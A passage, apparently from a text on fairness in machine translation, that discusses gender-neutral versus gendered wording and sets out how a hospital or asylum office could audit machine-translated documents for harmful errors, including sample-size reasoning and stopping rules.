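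*Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* notes that some researchers who want fairer translations promote gender-neutral wording, while others want systems to preserve gender. Women in countries with gendered languages have campaigned for feminine titles such as *la presidenta*, which a system that neutralised everything would remove. When the source calls someone a woman, translating this as "the person" loses information that may have been the point of the sentence.

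Both camps hold a language ideology, so a developer can't avoid the dispute by calling either choice neutral. But which choice is more intrusive depends on the text. A translator can ask whether a wording makes the writer seem to take a position that isn't in the source. *Niñe* would do that in a school's letter about lunch, and so would the masculine in an essay whose author had used "they" throughout. Where the target language has a familiar neutral phrase that keeps the meaning, as English does with "they", the critics' objection to unfamiliar forms is weak.

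### Auditing a hospital's translations

If an emergency department in the United States used MT to translate its discharge instructions into Spanish, Chinese and Armenian, the people affected would include patients who read little English, relatives who look after them, and nurses who answer their calls. Some patients can't read well in any language, so even a perfect written translation wouldn't help them. The hospital should talk to patients and interpreters to find this out before choosing software.

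It should then define a harmful error, perhaps as one that could lead a patient who follows the instructions to take the wrong medicine or dose, miss a warning sign, or fail to come back when necessary. A difference in the rate of such errors between languages is a quality-of-service gap. Gender matters less here because Spanish commands such as *tome*, "take", have the same form whatever the patient's gender, so a good WinoMT score would be almost no evidence that the instructions are safe.

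To measure the harm, the hospital could translate the same real instructions into all three languages. Two bilingual clinicians would judge each translation separately, without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced it. If they often disagreed, the definition would need more work. Since US rules require human review of such text, the clinicians should judge the reviewed version that patients receive as well as the raw output. The hospital should also ask some patients to explain the instructions in their own words, because a translation can be accurate and still confuse people.

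The number of instructions matters. If the clinicians find no harmful errors in n sets, the highest rate p that is still reasonably compatible with the result (at 95% confidence) comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

This makes p about 3/n. A clean result on 100 sets would not rule out a rate of 3% of patients. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 sets in each language, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000. Few hospitals could afford that, and it would be cheaper to have a person permanently check every dose and warning sign.

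Software also changes after the test. One person Harvey and colleagues interviewed wanted a list of "30 cases that should not fail" after any update. The hospital could build such a list from the instructions that would be most dangerous to mistranslate and the errors it had already found, then test the system on it whenever the supplier changed the model.

Patients can object to a machine translation only if they know they have received one. Each sheet should include the English, a note that software produced the first draft, and a phone number that someone answers in the patient's language. Even then, complaints will miss many errors, because a wrong dose in a fluent sentence looks normal. Interpreters and pharmacists are more likely to notice, so they need the authority to suspend machine translation into a language without waiting for the purchasing department. Armenian speakers should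 help set the acceptable error rate before anyone sees the results, and they should be able to reject any use of machine translation without an interpreter.

The hospital should also write its stopping rules in advance. It might suspend a language after any life-threatening error in a reviewed translation until it finds the cause. It might also suspend a language if patients understand the new sheets less well than the help they had before. If it suspended only Armenian, Armenian speakers would get worse service than Spanish speakers unless the hospital paid for interpreters. Withdrawing the Spanish sheets too would close the gap but help nobody.

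An asylum office would need different answers, because its officials have power over the people whose words they read. There, an error is harmful if it changes who did what, when or where, as when "we" replaced "I" in an Afghan woman's statement. Applicants should see the translation beside the original, with an interpreter's help, before anyone decides their case, and the office should keep a copy of both. If a machine translation appears to contradict something else the applicant has said, officials should stop relying on it until a human translator has checked the passage. An office that can't afford that check shouldn't refuse anyone because of the contradiction.
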